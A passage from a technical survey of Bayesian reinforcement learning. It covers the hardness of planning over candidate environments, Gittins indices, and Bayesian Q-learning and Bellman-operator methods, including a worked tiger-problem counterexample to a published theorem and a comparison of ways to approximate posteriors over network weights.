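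*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent has no prior over several environments and must do well in the worst of them. For some restricted kinds of policy, moving from one environment to several raises the problem from NP-complete to complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Other classes of problem, such as those with deterministic transitions and observations, stay NP-complete because choosing an environment at random produces another problem of the same class. A Bayesian agent treats its environment as chosen at random according to its prior, and a random choice among partially observable MDPs is itself a partially observable MDP. So with a finite list of candidate environments, learning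 is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than planning in a general partially observable MDP.

All these planning results assume that the agent knows the candidate environments. If it has to learn them too, it may also need an exponential amount of experience. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) restates a 2021 lower bound by Kwon and colleagues for a learner that plays many episodes, each in an MDP drawn from the same unknown collection. Their construction, which resembles a combination lock, has *n* MDPs and *A* actions, and the best policy takes one particular sequence of *n* − 1 actions. Any algorithm needs on the order of *A*ⁿ⁻¹ samples to get close to that policy, or about a million samples with 10 actions and 7 MDPs. The bound applies when the MDPs are not required to behave noticeably differently from one another.

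### Bandits, where exact solutions go furthest

Hardness results describe the worst problems in a class, and some useful problems are much easier. Jacko calls it a myth that the exact solution is intractable for a two-armed trial of medical treatments. The exact calculation works backwards from the last patient, and a published calculation reached 100 patients in 1978. None of the studies Jacko lists from the next four decades reported a practical limit above 240 patients. One of them, from 2017, estimated that solving the problem for 3,500 patients would take the largest supercomputer of the day.

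Jacko's program could handle up to 4,440 patients on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory when it only had to output the best first treatment, because it could discard the values for later patients as it worked backwards. The limit fell to 1,440 when it had to store the best choice for every possible table of counts. The calculation takes minutes for about 1,000 patients, hours for 2,000 and days for 4,000.

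This is no longer feasible with ten arms instead of two, because there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible tables after 100 pulls. But if the agent discounts future rewards and the horizon is infinite, it can use an exact shortcut that Gittins and Jones discovered in 1974. Each arm gets a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on what the agent knows about that arm. Always playing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. For an arm that either gives a reward or doesn't, the index depends on two counts, and only 5,151 pairs of counts are possible within 100 pulls.

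An arm's index is the fixed reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and playing the arm at least once more, with the option to switch to the fixed reward later. The uncertain arm in the earlier example gives a reward of 1 with a probability equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4. Its average reward is 0.5, but with a discount factor of 0.9 its index is about 0.655, and the difference is the value of what the agent may learn. After one failure, the index drops to about 0.543. The sure arm's reward of 0.6 lies between the two index values, so an agent following the index rule tries the uncertain arm first and switches to the sure arm if that first try fails, which matches the plan from the full calculation.

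This shortcut works only if the arms are independent, so that playing one neither changes the others nor provides evidence about them. The tiger's two doors violate this condition, because finding the tiger behind one shows that the other is safe. In an MDP, an action also changes the state, and therefore the consequences of every later action. A finite horizon also rules out the shortcut, because the remaining time shrinks for all the arms together. Jacko recommends a generalisation by Peter Whittle as the more accurate approximation in that case, and notes that with only two arms, computing indices saves little over solving the whole problem.

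### A few hypotheses, or uncertainty that ends quickly

A short list of candidate environments can also keep planning manageable. Chadès and colleagues tested this on the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four management actions. With two population states, a five-step plan specifies 31 decisions, one for each situation that could arise, so there are 4³¹ possible plans, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The faster of their two exact algorithms discarded plans that were not best under any belief and finished the five steps in 107 seconds. Planning much further ahead required approximation. The best approximate solver updated values only at sampled beliefs, and after half an hour its successive value functions still differed by 0.055.

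In another version of the problem, with 81 population states but only two candidate models, the same solver brought that difference below 0.001 in 19 seconds. The number of models seems to have mattered more than the number of states, although two test problems are too few to establish a rule. Peron and colleagues (2017) report in *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* that convergence is very slow for all but trivial problems of this type.

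Planning is also easier if the agent is certain to identify its environment soon. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define the information horizon as the number of steps after which the agent will know its environment for certain, whatever policy it follows and whatever it observes. After that, the Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for the known environment, so the planner can solve each candidate MDP separately and plan over beliefs only for the steps before the horizon.

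Suppose there are |Θ| candidates, |S| states, |A| actions, *H* steps in total and |X| combinations of state and belief. Ordinary value iteration then takes time proportional to |Θ||S||A||X|*H*. With an information horizon of *I*, this becomes

$$|\Theta|\,|S|\,|A|\,\big(|X|\,I + |S|\,(H-I)\big).$$

With 10 states, a million combinations, 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 5, the calculation is about 200 times faster. It still goes through every combination during the first 5 steps, so Arumugam and Singh describe even this version as computationally intractable in general. The designer must also supply the information horizon, which is rarely known in advance.

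The information horizon is too strict a measure of difficulty for many simple problems. It is the worst case over all policies, including those that never try to learn. In the tiger problem, an agent could listen forever without becoming completely certain, because the hints are noisy, so the information horizon is infinite even though the problem can be solved by hand. The same is true of the machine of unknown type, which the agent could run slowly forever. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge this and suggest taking the worst case over a smaller set of policies.

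They also propose rounding each belief to the nearest member of a finite set, which reduces the number of beliefs and can shorten the information horizon. If every belief is within a distance δ of some member, the rounded plan loses at most 4δ(*H* − 1)*H*² in expected reward from the start. The distance between two beliefs is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any group of hypotheses. For ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires δ = 1/3,600. A set that fine needs at least 1,800 beliefs for two hypotheses, about 2.2 million for three and 2.3 billion for four. The bound is a worst case, so a coarser set may work well in practice, but without this guarantee.

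## Choosing what to be uncertain about: the environment, the Q-values or the Bellman operator

An agent can act well without predicting everything its environment will do, as long as it knows how much each action is worth. Many researchers have therefore put the agent's probability distribution on something smaller than the whole environment. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe model-free methods with a prior over value functions or policies, and other methods use a prior over Bellman operators.

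The machine of unknown type shows how these choices differ. If it is sturdy, running it fast is worth 40 and running it slowly 39. If it is fragile, the values are 32.6 and 35.

| The prior covers | What the agent does not know about running fast | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Whether the machine breaks with probability 1/4 or 3/4 | The next state |
| The Q-values | Whether the optimal value is 40 or 32.6 | The whole return that follows |
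| The Bellman operator | How the reward plus the estimated next value is distributed | The bootstrapped target |

With a prior over environments, the agent can apply Bayes' rule directly, because the model predicts the same quantities the agent observes. However, the model must cover every detail of the next state, including irrelevant ones. A prior over Q-values only has to describe one number for each state and action, but the agent never observes a Q-value. Strens (2000) prefers to represent uncertainty about model parameters and notes that simple model-free algorithms cannot do this, although some represent uncertainty about the discounted return. A prior over Bellman operators also describes single numbers, and the agent gets one at every step, but that number depends on the agent's current estimates.

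### Beliefs about Q-values

Dearden, Friedman and Russell developed the Q-value option in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). For each state and action, they assume that the total discounted reward from taking that action and then behaving optimally is normally distributed, with unknown mean and precision (the inverse of the variance). The mean is the Q-value. The agent represents its belief about both unknowns with a normal-gamma distribution, which has four parameters.

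The update is simple when the agent sees complete returns. Suppose its estimate for running fast has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 7.1 (in their notation, λ = 1, α = 2 and β = 50), and it then sees four returns with a mean of 38 and a variance of 25. The new mean is (30 + 4 × 38)/5 = 36.4, and the standard deviation drops to about 2.9.

One argument for modelling the return as normally distributed is the central limit theorem, since a return is a sum of many random rewards. This argument works best when the discount factor is close to 1. At a discount factor of 0.8, the first five rewards make up two thirds of the total weight, so the sum may be far from normal.

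The simplest way to use these beliefs is to draw one value for each action and take the action with the highest draw, an early form of posterior sampling. This selects each action with the probability that the agent believes it is best, but ignores how much better it might be. Dearden and colleagues therefore also propose adding the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning an action's true value, to that action's mean.

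For the machine, the means are 36.3 for running fast and 37 for running slowly. Learning that fast running is worth 40 would make the agent switch and gain 3, which happens half the time, so the information is worth 1.5 and the total for running fast is 37.8. Learning that slow running is worth only 35 would gain 1.3, also half the time, so the total for running slowly is 37.65. The agent therefore runs the machine fast, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. However, the 0.65 added to slow running is for information that slow running cannot provide, because neither type of machine ever breaks when run slowly. The value of perfect information is only an upper bound on the value of what the agent can learn from one try. In experiments by Dearden and colleagues, this rule still did better than every other exploration method they tried.

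To keep the computation manageable, they also assume that the beliefs about different states and actions stay independent. In the machine problem, this would give probability 1/4 to fast running being worth 40 and slow running being worth 35, a combination that neither type has. They expect the assumption to fail because the Bellman equation links the values to one another.

The harder problem is getting evidence about the Q-values, because after one step the agent has observed a reward and a next state but not the rest of the return. Dearden and colleagues use the agent's current belief about the next state's value in place of the missing return.

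*Assumed Density Filtering Q-learning* (Jeong, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a faster version of this idea. Each Q-value has an independent normal distribution, and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state serves as the likelihood. The value of the next state is the maximum of several normal variables, which is not normal, so the exact posterior is not normal either. The algorithm replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The mean and variance have exact formulas when there are two actions, and the algorithm approximates them when there are more.

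When one next action is clearly the best, the update moves the mean toward the target by the fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{s,a}^2}{\sigma_{s,a}^2+\gamma^2\sigma_{s'}^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

where σ²ₛ,ₐ is the variance of the current belief, σ²ₛ′ is the variance of the belief about the next state's value, and σ²_w allows for randomness in the environment. Suppose running fast has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the next state has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 5. With a reward of 10, γ = 0.8 and no extra noise, the target is 38 and the fraction is 0.86, so the mean rises to 36.9. The agent learns quickly from a reliable target and slowly from an uncertain one, without a hand-picked step size. As the variances shrink to zero, the update becomes ordinary Q-learning, which Jeong and colleagues prove for two actions.

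They also trained a neural network to output a mean and a variance for each action and tested it on six Atari games, with three training runs per game. The network clearly beat two standard versions of deep Q-learning on four games and matched them on Pong. The exception was Breakout, the only one of the six games in which no moving object gets in the agent's way.

### Why a bootstrapped target is not a sample of the true Q-value

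Both methods treat a target as if it were evidence about the true Q-value. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) objects that a target made from the agent's own estimates has an error that depends on those estimates, and that the usual Bayesian model ignores this dependence.

In the earlier Q-learning example, running fast gave a target of 34 if the machine kept working and 26 if it broke. For a sturdy machine the expected target is 32, while the true Q-value is 40. If the agent collects a million such targets while its estimates stay fixed, a posterior computed as if the targets were noisy samples of the Q-value will concentrate tightly around 32.

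Repeated updates can also count the same information many times. In the example with the standard deviation of 5, suppose the transition is deterministic and the agent makes it 100 times without learning anything new about the next state. The target's standard deviation is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the agent cannot know the Q-value more precisely than that. But if the agent treats each target as an independent observation, the standard deviation of its belief about the Q-value falls to 0.4. Adding noise to the likelihood makes the standard deviation shrink more slowly, but the agent still counts the same information repeatedly.

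Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, add that the likelihood changes whenever the algorithm updates its target network. Posteriors computed before and after an update are therefore based on different likelihoods, and the sequence of posteriors is not guaranteed to concentrate on the true Q-values, or to concentrate at all.

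### The target as a transformed random variable

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* keeps the targets and changes what the posterior is about. Let ω be the weights of the Q-network. For a given state and action, the target is

$$b=r+\gamma\,\hat Q_\omega(s',a')$$

Here *a′* is the policy's next action, or the best one when the aim is the optimal policy. The network is known, so the target is a known function of two random quantities, the reward and the next state. In the machine example, the target is 34 with probability 3/4 and 26 with probability 1/4. Its mean, 32, is the result of applying the Bellman operator to the current estimates. The targets are therefore unbiased estimates of that result, even though they are biased estimates of the true Q-value.

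The agent now chooses a family of distributions for the target, with parameters φ, and a prior over φ. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\phi\mid\mathcal D_\omega)\;\propto\;p(\phi)\prod_i p(b_i\mid s_i,a_i,\phi)$$

The data carry the subscript ω because changing ω changes every label in the dataset. Averaging the predicted target over this posterior gives what the paper calls the Bayesian Bellman operator. The goal of training is to find weights at which the Q-network equals its own predicted target. The squared gap between the two is the mean squared Bayesian Bellman error.

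With the machine, a large set of transitions first gives an average target of 32. When the estimates for the two states rise to 40 and 30, the same transitions give targets of 42 and 34, which average 40 over the whole set. The estimate then equals the prediction, and training can stop.

To reduce the error by gradient descent, an algorithm must account for how a change in ω alters both the network's output and the posterior. Earlier methods left out the effect on the posterior, so their updates may not minimise any objective. The Bayesian version also avoids an old difficulty with squared Bellman errors, whose gradient contains a product of two averages over next states. Estimating that product without bias requires two independent next states from the same state and action, which an agent can seldom obtain. The Bayesian version instead uses two independent draws from the posterior, which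 require only computation.

The main theorem is that, for any fixed ω, the posterior concentrates in the limit of infinite data on the φ that best fits the target distribution. It assumes that this φ is unique, that the sampled states cover the state space, that the model is smooth and bounded, and that the prior rules out no parameters. If the model can represent the true distribution of targets, the predicted target converges to the true Bellman operator. If the model is normal with a fixed variance, the predicted target converges to the function closest to that operator, in squared error, that the model can represent. Conventional convergent methods have the same limit.

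The theorem establishes what the posterior describes only in the limit where the prior stops mattering, whereas Bayes-optimality concerns how the agent acts before then. The theorem also assumes that the data have sufficient coverage, which the agent must achieve through exploration.

The name "Bayesian Bellman operator" can also mislead, because the Q-function in the 2021 paper takes a state and an action but not the history, so it cannot account for the value of what the agent will learn later. *Bayesian Exploration Networks*, by Fellows and colleagues, lists the 2021 control algorithm among the methods that can be far from Bayes-optimal.

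### Two update speeds and the target network

For a neural network, the exact posterior is out of reach. The 2021 paper approximates it with an ensemble in which each network has its own randomly drawn prior. Each member has two sets of weights. The first, ψ, fits the targets. The second, ω, produces them and moves slowly toward ψ:

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\beta(\omega-\psi)$$

The step size β shrinks faster than the step size for ψ, so ψ can settle on the best fit for the current targets before they change much. At the end, the two sets of weights agree and the network matches its own predicted target.

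Conventional Q-learning uses a target network for stability. A posterior over Q-values gives no reason to have one, because the value being estimated and the fitted value are the same. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* keeps the two separate, as a target network does. One is a Q-function, and the other is the result of applying an uncertain Bellman operator to it.

The paper proves that the two-speed updates converge, but the proof assumes that ω has a stable point. This assumption can fail even in a small problem. Suppose one weight *w* gives two states the values *w* and 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, there are no rewards, and γ is 0.9, so the correct weight is zero. Both states have the target 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*, and the single weight that fits these targets best, with both states counted equally, is 1.08*w*. The slow weight therefore keeps moving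 toward a value 8% larger than itself and grows without bound, however slowly it moves. The full gradient takes into account that the best fit depends on *w*, so it reduces the squared gap between *w* and 1.08*w*, which brings *w* to zero.

The experiments on policy evaluation agree with this. On a well-known counterexample by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, where the simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), provably diverges, the Bayesian method converged to the correct values, and did so faster than two conventional methods designed to converge. Methods that ignored the posterior's dependence on ω were less stable on three further tasks with neural networks.

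The paper also tests exploration on two control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart. The agent is penalized for every movement and gets a reward only after hundreds of well-directed steps. The baseline is soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy network alongside its Q-network and encourages random actions. Soft actor-critic failed on both tasks and learned to do nothing, which avoids the movement penalty. A version adjusted to explore more reached the goal in one of five training runs. The Bayesian algorithm, which picks one ensemble member per episode and follows its policy, succeeded in all five runs on both tasks.

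A version without separate target weights also failed on both tasks, which Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson take as evidence that sampling from the correct posterior is essential. But target networks also stabilise non-Bayesian algorithms, so removing them could have caused the failure regardless of which posterior was sampled. The success against soft actor-critic is clearer evidence, but it shows that sustained exploration helps and cannot show that the exploration was Bayes-optimal.

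### Distributions that reproduce themselves

Many practical algorithms alternate between inferring a distribution over Q-values from the current targets and copying that distribution into the target network. In *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (2024), van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith ask whether this process converges when the dataset is finite. If the result depended on the starting distribution, it would make no sense to call it the posterior given the data.

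Their epistemic Bellman operator acts on a probability distribution *P* over complete tables of Q-values. It draws a table *Q* from *P*, applies an ordinary Bellman operator *B*, and adds random noise ε that represents the uncertainty left by the data:

$$\mathcal B P=\text{the distribution of } B(Q)+\varepsilon,\qquad Q\sim P$$

The noise has to be independent of *Q*. The operator is a contraction, which means that it brings any two starting distributions closer together by a factor of at least γ each time. The proof measures the distance between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which pairs draws from one with draws from the other so that the average gap within the pairs is as small as possible. Let *X* and *Y* be such a pair. The proof adds the same noise to both, which it may do because this changes neither distribution on its own. The noise then cancels:

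$$\|B(X)+\varepsilon-B(Y)-\varepsilon\|=\|B(X)-B(Y)\|\le\gamma\,\|X-Y\|$$

Repeating the operation therefore leads to the same distribution wherever it starts. When the policy is fixed and the noise has zero mean, the mean of this distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation.

The process converges, but its limit need not be the correct posterior. Suppose a machine can only run slowly, and the agent's belief about its average reward is normal with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3. With γ = 0.8, the value is five times the average reward, so the correct belief about the value has a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 15. Each application of the epistemic operator multiplies *Q* by 0.8, adds 7 and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 3. The variance *v* converges to the solution of *v* = 0.64*v* + 9, which is 25. The limit therefore has the correct mean,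 but its standard deviation is 5, a third of the correct value.

The discrepancy arises because the same unknown reward recurs at every step. If it is higher than expected once, it is higher every time, but under the operator, errors at different steps partly cancel. The resulting spread is too small in a problem with loops, so an agent that explores according to its uncertainty could explore far too little. If the agent never returns to a state and the unknown rewards are independent, each reward enters a value only once and the operator gives the right spread.

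*Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Vaart, 2026) also uses the operator to predict that posterior sampling with bootstrapped targets shares Q-learning's upward bias. If two actions are each worth 10 and the agent's belief about each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the larger of two draws averages 10.56. The usual remedy also applies here, which is to choose the action using one draw and estimate its value using another. Experiments in a small MDP confirmed both the bias and the remedy. It is still a conjecture that the corrected operator is a contraction.

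### A posterior over the optimal Q-function

Guo and colleagues return to Q-values but avoid separate targets. Their problems have a terminal state and no discounting. For each state and action the agent has tried, the Bellman equation fixes the expected reward:

$$\bar r_{s,a}=Q_\theta(s,a)-\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')\big]$$

The same parameters θ appear in both terms on the right, so the likelihood depends on whether a candidate Q-function is consistent with itself and with the observed reward, not on how closely the network matches a frozen copy of itself. The posterior is the prior restricted to the candidates that meet this condition.

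Their simplest example has one state besides the goal. Action 1 keeps the agent in that state and action 2 takes it to the goal, each with a reward of −1. After trying only action 1, the agent knows that action 2 is worth exactly 1 more than action 1. Any pair of values with that difference is still possible, so the posterior lies along a line, and the prior alone determines how probability is distributed along it. A single best-fitting Q-function would not show this remaining uncertainty. Trying action 2 then fixes its value at −1 and the value of action 1 at −2.

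This gives the posterior a constant meaning, but it is hard to compute. With deterministic rewards, a candidate either satisfies the equation exactly or has probability zero, and sampling algorithms cannot move around such a thin set. Guo and colleagues add artificial noise and gradually reduce it while tracking a population of candidates. Without further approximation, the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps.

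The expectation in the formula is a bigger obstacle because it requires the probabilities of the next states. Their main setting assumes that the agent knows these or learns them on its first visit. Otherwise, they suggest modelling the transitions as well, which brings back the environment model that a prior over Q-values was supposed to avoid. Replacing the expectation with the one next state that the agent observed avoids the model but biases the likelihood. The difficulty arises because the prior is on the optimal Q-function alone, which does not determine how probable the observed transitions were.

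Even a perfect posterior over optimal Q-values would leave out the value of learning. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows where the tiger is would get −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 from listening once and then taking the gold. This value is the same for both positions of the tiger, so the posterior puts all its probability on 89 for listening, but listening is worth 61.9 to an agent that does not know where the tiger is.

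### Can targets replace observations of the environment?

To account for learning, the Q-function must depend on the history. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* combines this with a posterior fitted to targets. The target at step *t* becomes

$$b_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\omega(h_{t+1},a')$$

and the agent updates its belief about φ with one factor for each past target:

$$p(\phi\mid\mathcal D_\omega(h_t))\;\propto\;p(\phi)\prod_{i<t}p(b_i\mid h_i,a_i,\phi;\omega)$$

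Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that, for any suitable Q-network, a posterior fitted to these one-dimensional targets still predicts an average target equal to the result of the true Bayesian Bellman operator, which uses the full history. Fellows and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether the agent is uncertain about the environment or about the Bellman operator.

The tiger problem is a counterexample. Suppose the Q-network already holds the exact values. At the start the agent listens, receives a reward of −1, and hears a hint for the left or the right. The two hints are mirror images, so the next history has a value of 69.9 after either one, and the target is −1 + 0.9 × 69.9 = 61.9. This target is the same whichever side the tiger is on, so a posterior fitted to targets stays at 1/2, while the true posterior moves to 0.85.

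The second hint does change the target. If the first hint was for the left, a second hint for the left gives a lead of two and a target of 75.1, while one for the right cancels the lead and gives a target of 54.7. The posterior fitted to targets therefore contains information from the second hint but still none from the first.

| Hints heard | True probability that the tiger is on the left | Probability from the targets |
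|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 0.85 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.15 |

These errors affect the values and can change the decision. After one hint for the left, the true operator gives 23.5 for opening the right door, and the prediction from targets gives −155. After two such hints, the agent should open the right door, which is worth 84.6, compared with 82.3 for listening. The prediction from targets gives 23.5 for opening the door and 80.2 for listening, so an agent that used it would keep listening.

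The mistake is in the last step of the published proof. Until then, the proof correctly averages over the posterior for φ given the past targets and the full history, since the targets are calculated from the history and add no information to it. The last step replaces this posterior with the one given the target dataset alone. The dataset contains earlier histories, but the likelihood uses them only as inputs for predicting targets, not as evidence. After only the first hint, this distinction makes no difference, because the only history in the dataset is the empty one from before the hint.

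The replacement is valid if the targets are sufficient statistics for φ, meaning that once the agent knows them, it can learn nothing more about the environment from the rest of the history. Fellows and colleagues invoke the sufficiency principle, which allows an inference to rest on a sufficient statistic alone, but the principle does not show that a given statistic is sufficient. The targets are sufficient in the case of the machine of unknown type. Running fast leads to a working or a broken machine, and because these have different values, the agent can tell from the target which one occurred. No other action provides evidence about the type.

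A Q-network that has not yet learned the tiger problem's symmetry will usually give the two hints slightly different values. If the agent knew the distribution of targets exactly, it could identify the hint from even a tiny difference, and the theorem's equality would hold. But the difference disappears as the network approaches the correct values, and well before then, a model that spreads probability smoothly over nearby targets could no longer distinguish the hints. When the states are images, very different images can lead to the same target, so some loss of information is likely even without an exact symmetry.

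The paper argues that this merging of outcomes is an advantage because an environment model may contain information that is irrelevant to the best policy. Some of that information is irrelevant, but two outcomes can be equally valuable now and still require opposite actions later, as the two hints do.

Conditioning the posterior on the full history restores the equality for every Q-network. The agent can still predict values using a one-dimensional target, because it only needs the target's average. But to update its belief, it needs the probability of the observed states and rewards under each φ, which is the high-dimensional model the method was meant to avoid. A less demanding fix is to add to each target whatever information makes it sufficient, such as the direction of the hint, but the designer must then know which details are informative about φ.

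The counterexample refutes the theorem as stated, so solving the equation for predicted targets is not guaranteed to give a Bayes-optimal policy. A trained BEN agent may still succeed, because its Q-network receives the hints as part of the history and can learn to respond to them directly.

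## Choosing the prior, the likelihood and the inference method

An agent needs a prior, a likelihood and a way to compute the posterior, whether it is uncertain about the environment, the Q-values or the Bellman operator. In the tiger problem, a designer can write down the prior and the likelihood immediately. The tiger is on each side with probability 1/2, and each hint is correct with probability 0.85. With a neural network, the unknowns are thousands of weights with no individual meaning. Most researchers have chosen the prior and the likelihood for convenience and worked mainly on the inference method.

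### Why a prior over weights is hard to interpret

The usual prior draws every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Van der Vaart uses a standard deviation of 1 for a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, and tests it on Deep Sea, a grid where only one exact sequence of moves earns a reward of 1. The input has a single nonzero entry, so each unit in the first layer receives a number with variance 1. The units shrink negative numbers almost to zero, which halves the average square. Each unit in the second layer adds up 50 of the resulting numbers, for a variance of 25. The same halving happens there, and each Q-value is the sum of 50 numbers from that layer, for a variance of 625.

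If we ignore the constant terms in each layer, the prior standard deviation of a Q-value is therefore 25, in a game where no policy can earn more than 1. With 100 units per layer it would be 50, so choosing a bigger network would by itself double the agent's prior uncertainty about the values.

A designer can correct the scale, but the relations between actions are harder to fix. In the tiger problem, opening the tiger's door is worth −410 and opening the other is worth 100, so exactly one door has a positive value. If a network has one output for each door, reversing the sign of every weight that feeds one output reverses the sign of that door's value. Both sets of weights are equally likely under the prior, so it gives probability 1/2 to the two values having the same sign, which never happens. The same is true of any prior that draws the weights independently from distributions symmetric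 around zero.

*Priors Matter* (Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) calls it nearly impossible to translate a real-world prior into a prior over network parameters. The Bayesian exploration network (BEN) of Fellows and colleagues has the same difficulty, because its prior is over the parameters of a model of the targets. In the experiments with BEN, this prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.1.

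### Squared error and normal errors

Q-networks usually learn by minimising squared temporal-difference errors. If these errors, written δ, are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is

$$-\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \delta_i^2+\text{constant}.$$

Minimizing the squared error therefore gives the weights θ that make the data most probable if the errors are normally distributed. Adding a penalty on the squared weights is equivalent to placing a normal prior on them.

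Ordinary Q-learning without such a penalty uses only the location of the minimum, which does not depend on σ. For a Bayesian agent, σ also determines how fast the posterior narrows. After a large number *n* of independent observations of one value, the standard deviation of the agent's belief is about σ/√*n*, so a σ that is ten times too small makes the agent as confident after one observation as it should be after a hundred.

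In the tiger problem, no value of σ fits the errors, even when the network's values are exact. Opening a door at the start is worth −155, but the target is either 100 or −410, so the error is either 255 or −255 and never close to zero. Listening at the start gives a target of 61.9 after either hint, so its error is always zero.

Corollary 3.4 of *Bayesian Exploration Networks* shows where the shape of the target distribution comes from. The target *b* is a function of the reward and the next state, so its density follows from theirs by a change of variables. When the reward and next state are continuous, the density at *b* is an integral over all the combinations that produce that target:

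$$p(b\mid h,a,\phi)=\int_{\{(r,s')\,:\,\text{target}=b\}}\frac{p(r,s'\mid s,a,\phi)}{|J(r,s')|}$$

Here |*J*| measures how quickly the target changes as the reward and next state change. If each target corresponds to only one outcome, the integral reduces to a single term.

Suppose that the reward is always zero, the next state *s′* follows a standard normal distribution, and the network's discounted value for that state is 9*e*^*s′*. The target then has a median of 9 and a mean of 14.8. One target in twenty is below 1.7 and one in twenty is above 46. The skew comes entirely from the Q-function, since the next state is normally distributed. Fellows and colleagues conclude that the target distribution can be arbitrarily far from normal, depending on the function approximator.

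According to the corollary, an agent using this density also has the same Bayes-optimal policy as one that models rewards and next states. This claim relies on Theorem 3.2, to which the tiger problem is a counterexample, but the density formula does not rely on that theorem. BEN models the targets with a normalising flow, which passes a normal random number through a learned invertible function to produce distributions of many shapes.

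### Ways to approximate the posterior over weights

One popular substitute for the exact posterior over a large network's weights is an ensemble with fixed random prior functions. Each member adds the outputs of two networks, one that is trained and one that stays at its random initial weights. Where data are plentiful, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so the members agree. Where data are scarce, the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ, and the agent treats this disagreement as uncertainty.

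In linear problems with normal noise, a related recipe gives exact posterior samples. Suppose an unknown value has a standard normal prior and the agent measures it four times, with noise of variance 1. The correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.45. Each ensemble member draws a number from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance 1 to each measurement, and averages the five numbers. These averages also have a standard deviation of 0.45 across members. Without the fresh noise, their standard deviation would be 0.2. The ensembles in van der Vaart's experiments added no such noise, and for neural networks van der Vaart sees no theoretical reason to treat the fixed random functions as Bayesian priors.

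The Laplace approximation uses a single network and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where small changes to the weights quickly worsen the fit. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) estimates the width for each weight from *f*, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight. Apart from two tuning constants, the standard deviation after *n* steps is 1/√(*nf*), so a weight with *f* = 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 10,000 steps. The method takes one extra gradient calculation per update, and it matched an ensemble method on Deep Sea.

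Schmitt and colleagues' algorithm keeps one number per weight, so it ignores how the weights depend on each other. Suppose two weights have standard normal priors and the agent observes their sum 100 times, with noise of variance 1. The agent has learned nothing about their difference, whose standard deviation is still 1.41. Calculating it with one number per weight gives 0.14, which would wrongly suggest that there is little left to learn. Schmitt and colleagues justify the normal shape with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes the posterior once there are enough data for the prior to stop mattering. Their formula therefore has no term for the prior, which is a drawback early on, when data are scarce.

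Last-layer methods apply Bayes' rule only to the final layer of weights, where the problem is linear and the posterior is easy to compute. They treat the features from the earlier layers as known, so if two states have the same features, the agent is equally certain about both, even if it has visited only one.

Langevin methods sample all the weights by adding noise to gradient steps:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,z$$

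Here η is a small step size, *z* is standard normal noise and *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the process eventually visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. At *T* = 0, there is no noise and the weights climb to a peak of the posterior. These methods do not assume a particular shape for the posterior, but if it has many separate peaks, the process can stay near one of them for a very long time.

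### Sequential Monte Carlo against ordinary ensembles

Van der Vaart's dissertation tries to solve this problem with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of networks gradually from one distribution to another. The agent, SMC-DQN, has ten Q-networks, each with an importance weight. When 128 new transitions arrive, the algorithm raises their influence from zero to full in stages. At each stage it gives more weight to networks that predict the new data well, then moves all the networks with Langevin-type steps. Updating the target networks changes the training labels, and therefore the posterior, so the algorithm has to repeat the whole procedure.

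The size of a stage depends on the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² for importance weights *w*. For ten networks, this ranges from 1, when one network has all the weight, to 10, when all are weighted equally. The dissertation lists a minimum of 10%. If this is a share of the ensemble, the minimum for ten networks is 1, the lowest possible value, so it would hardly limit the stages. The agent also ignores the importance weights when it picks a network to follow for an episode, to explore more. Both choices weaken the connection with the exact posterior.

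Van der Vaart compared this agent with two ensembles of the same size, one with fixed random prior functions and one without.

| Task | Runs | Result against the plain ensemble | Result against the ensemble with random prior functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 30 × 30, and a noisy 20 × 20 version | 10 | Better | About equal |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 5 | Better | Much better |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 5 | Better | Equally fast at first, slightly better at the end |

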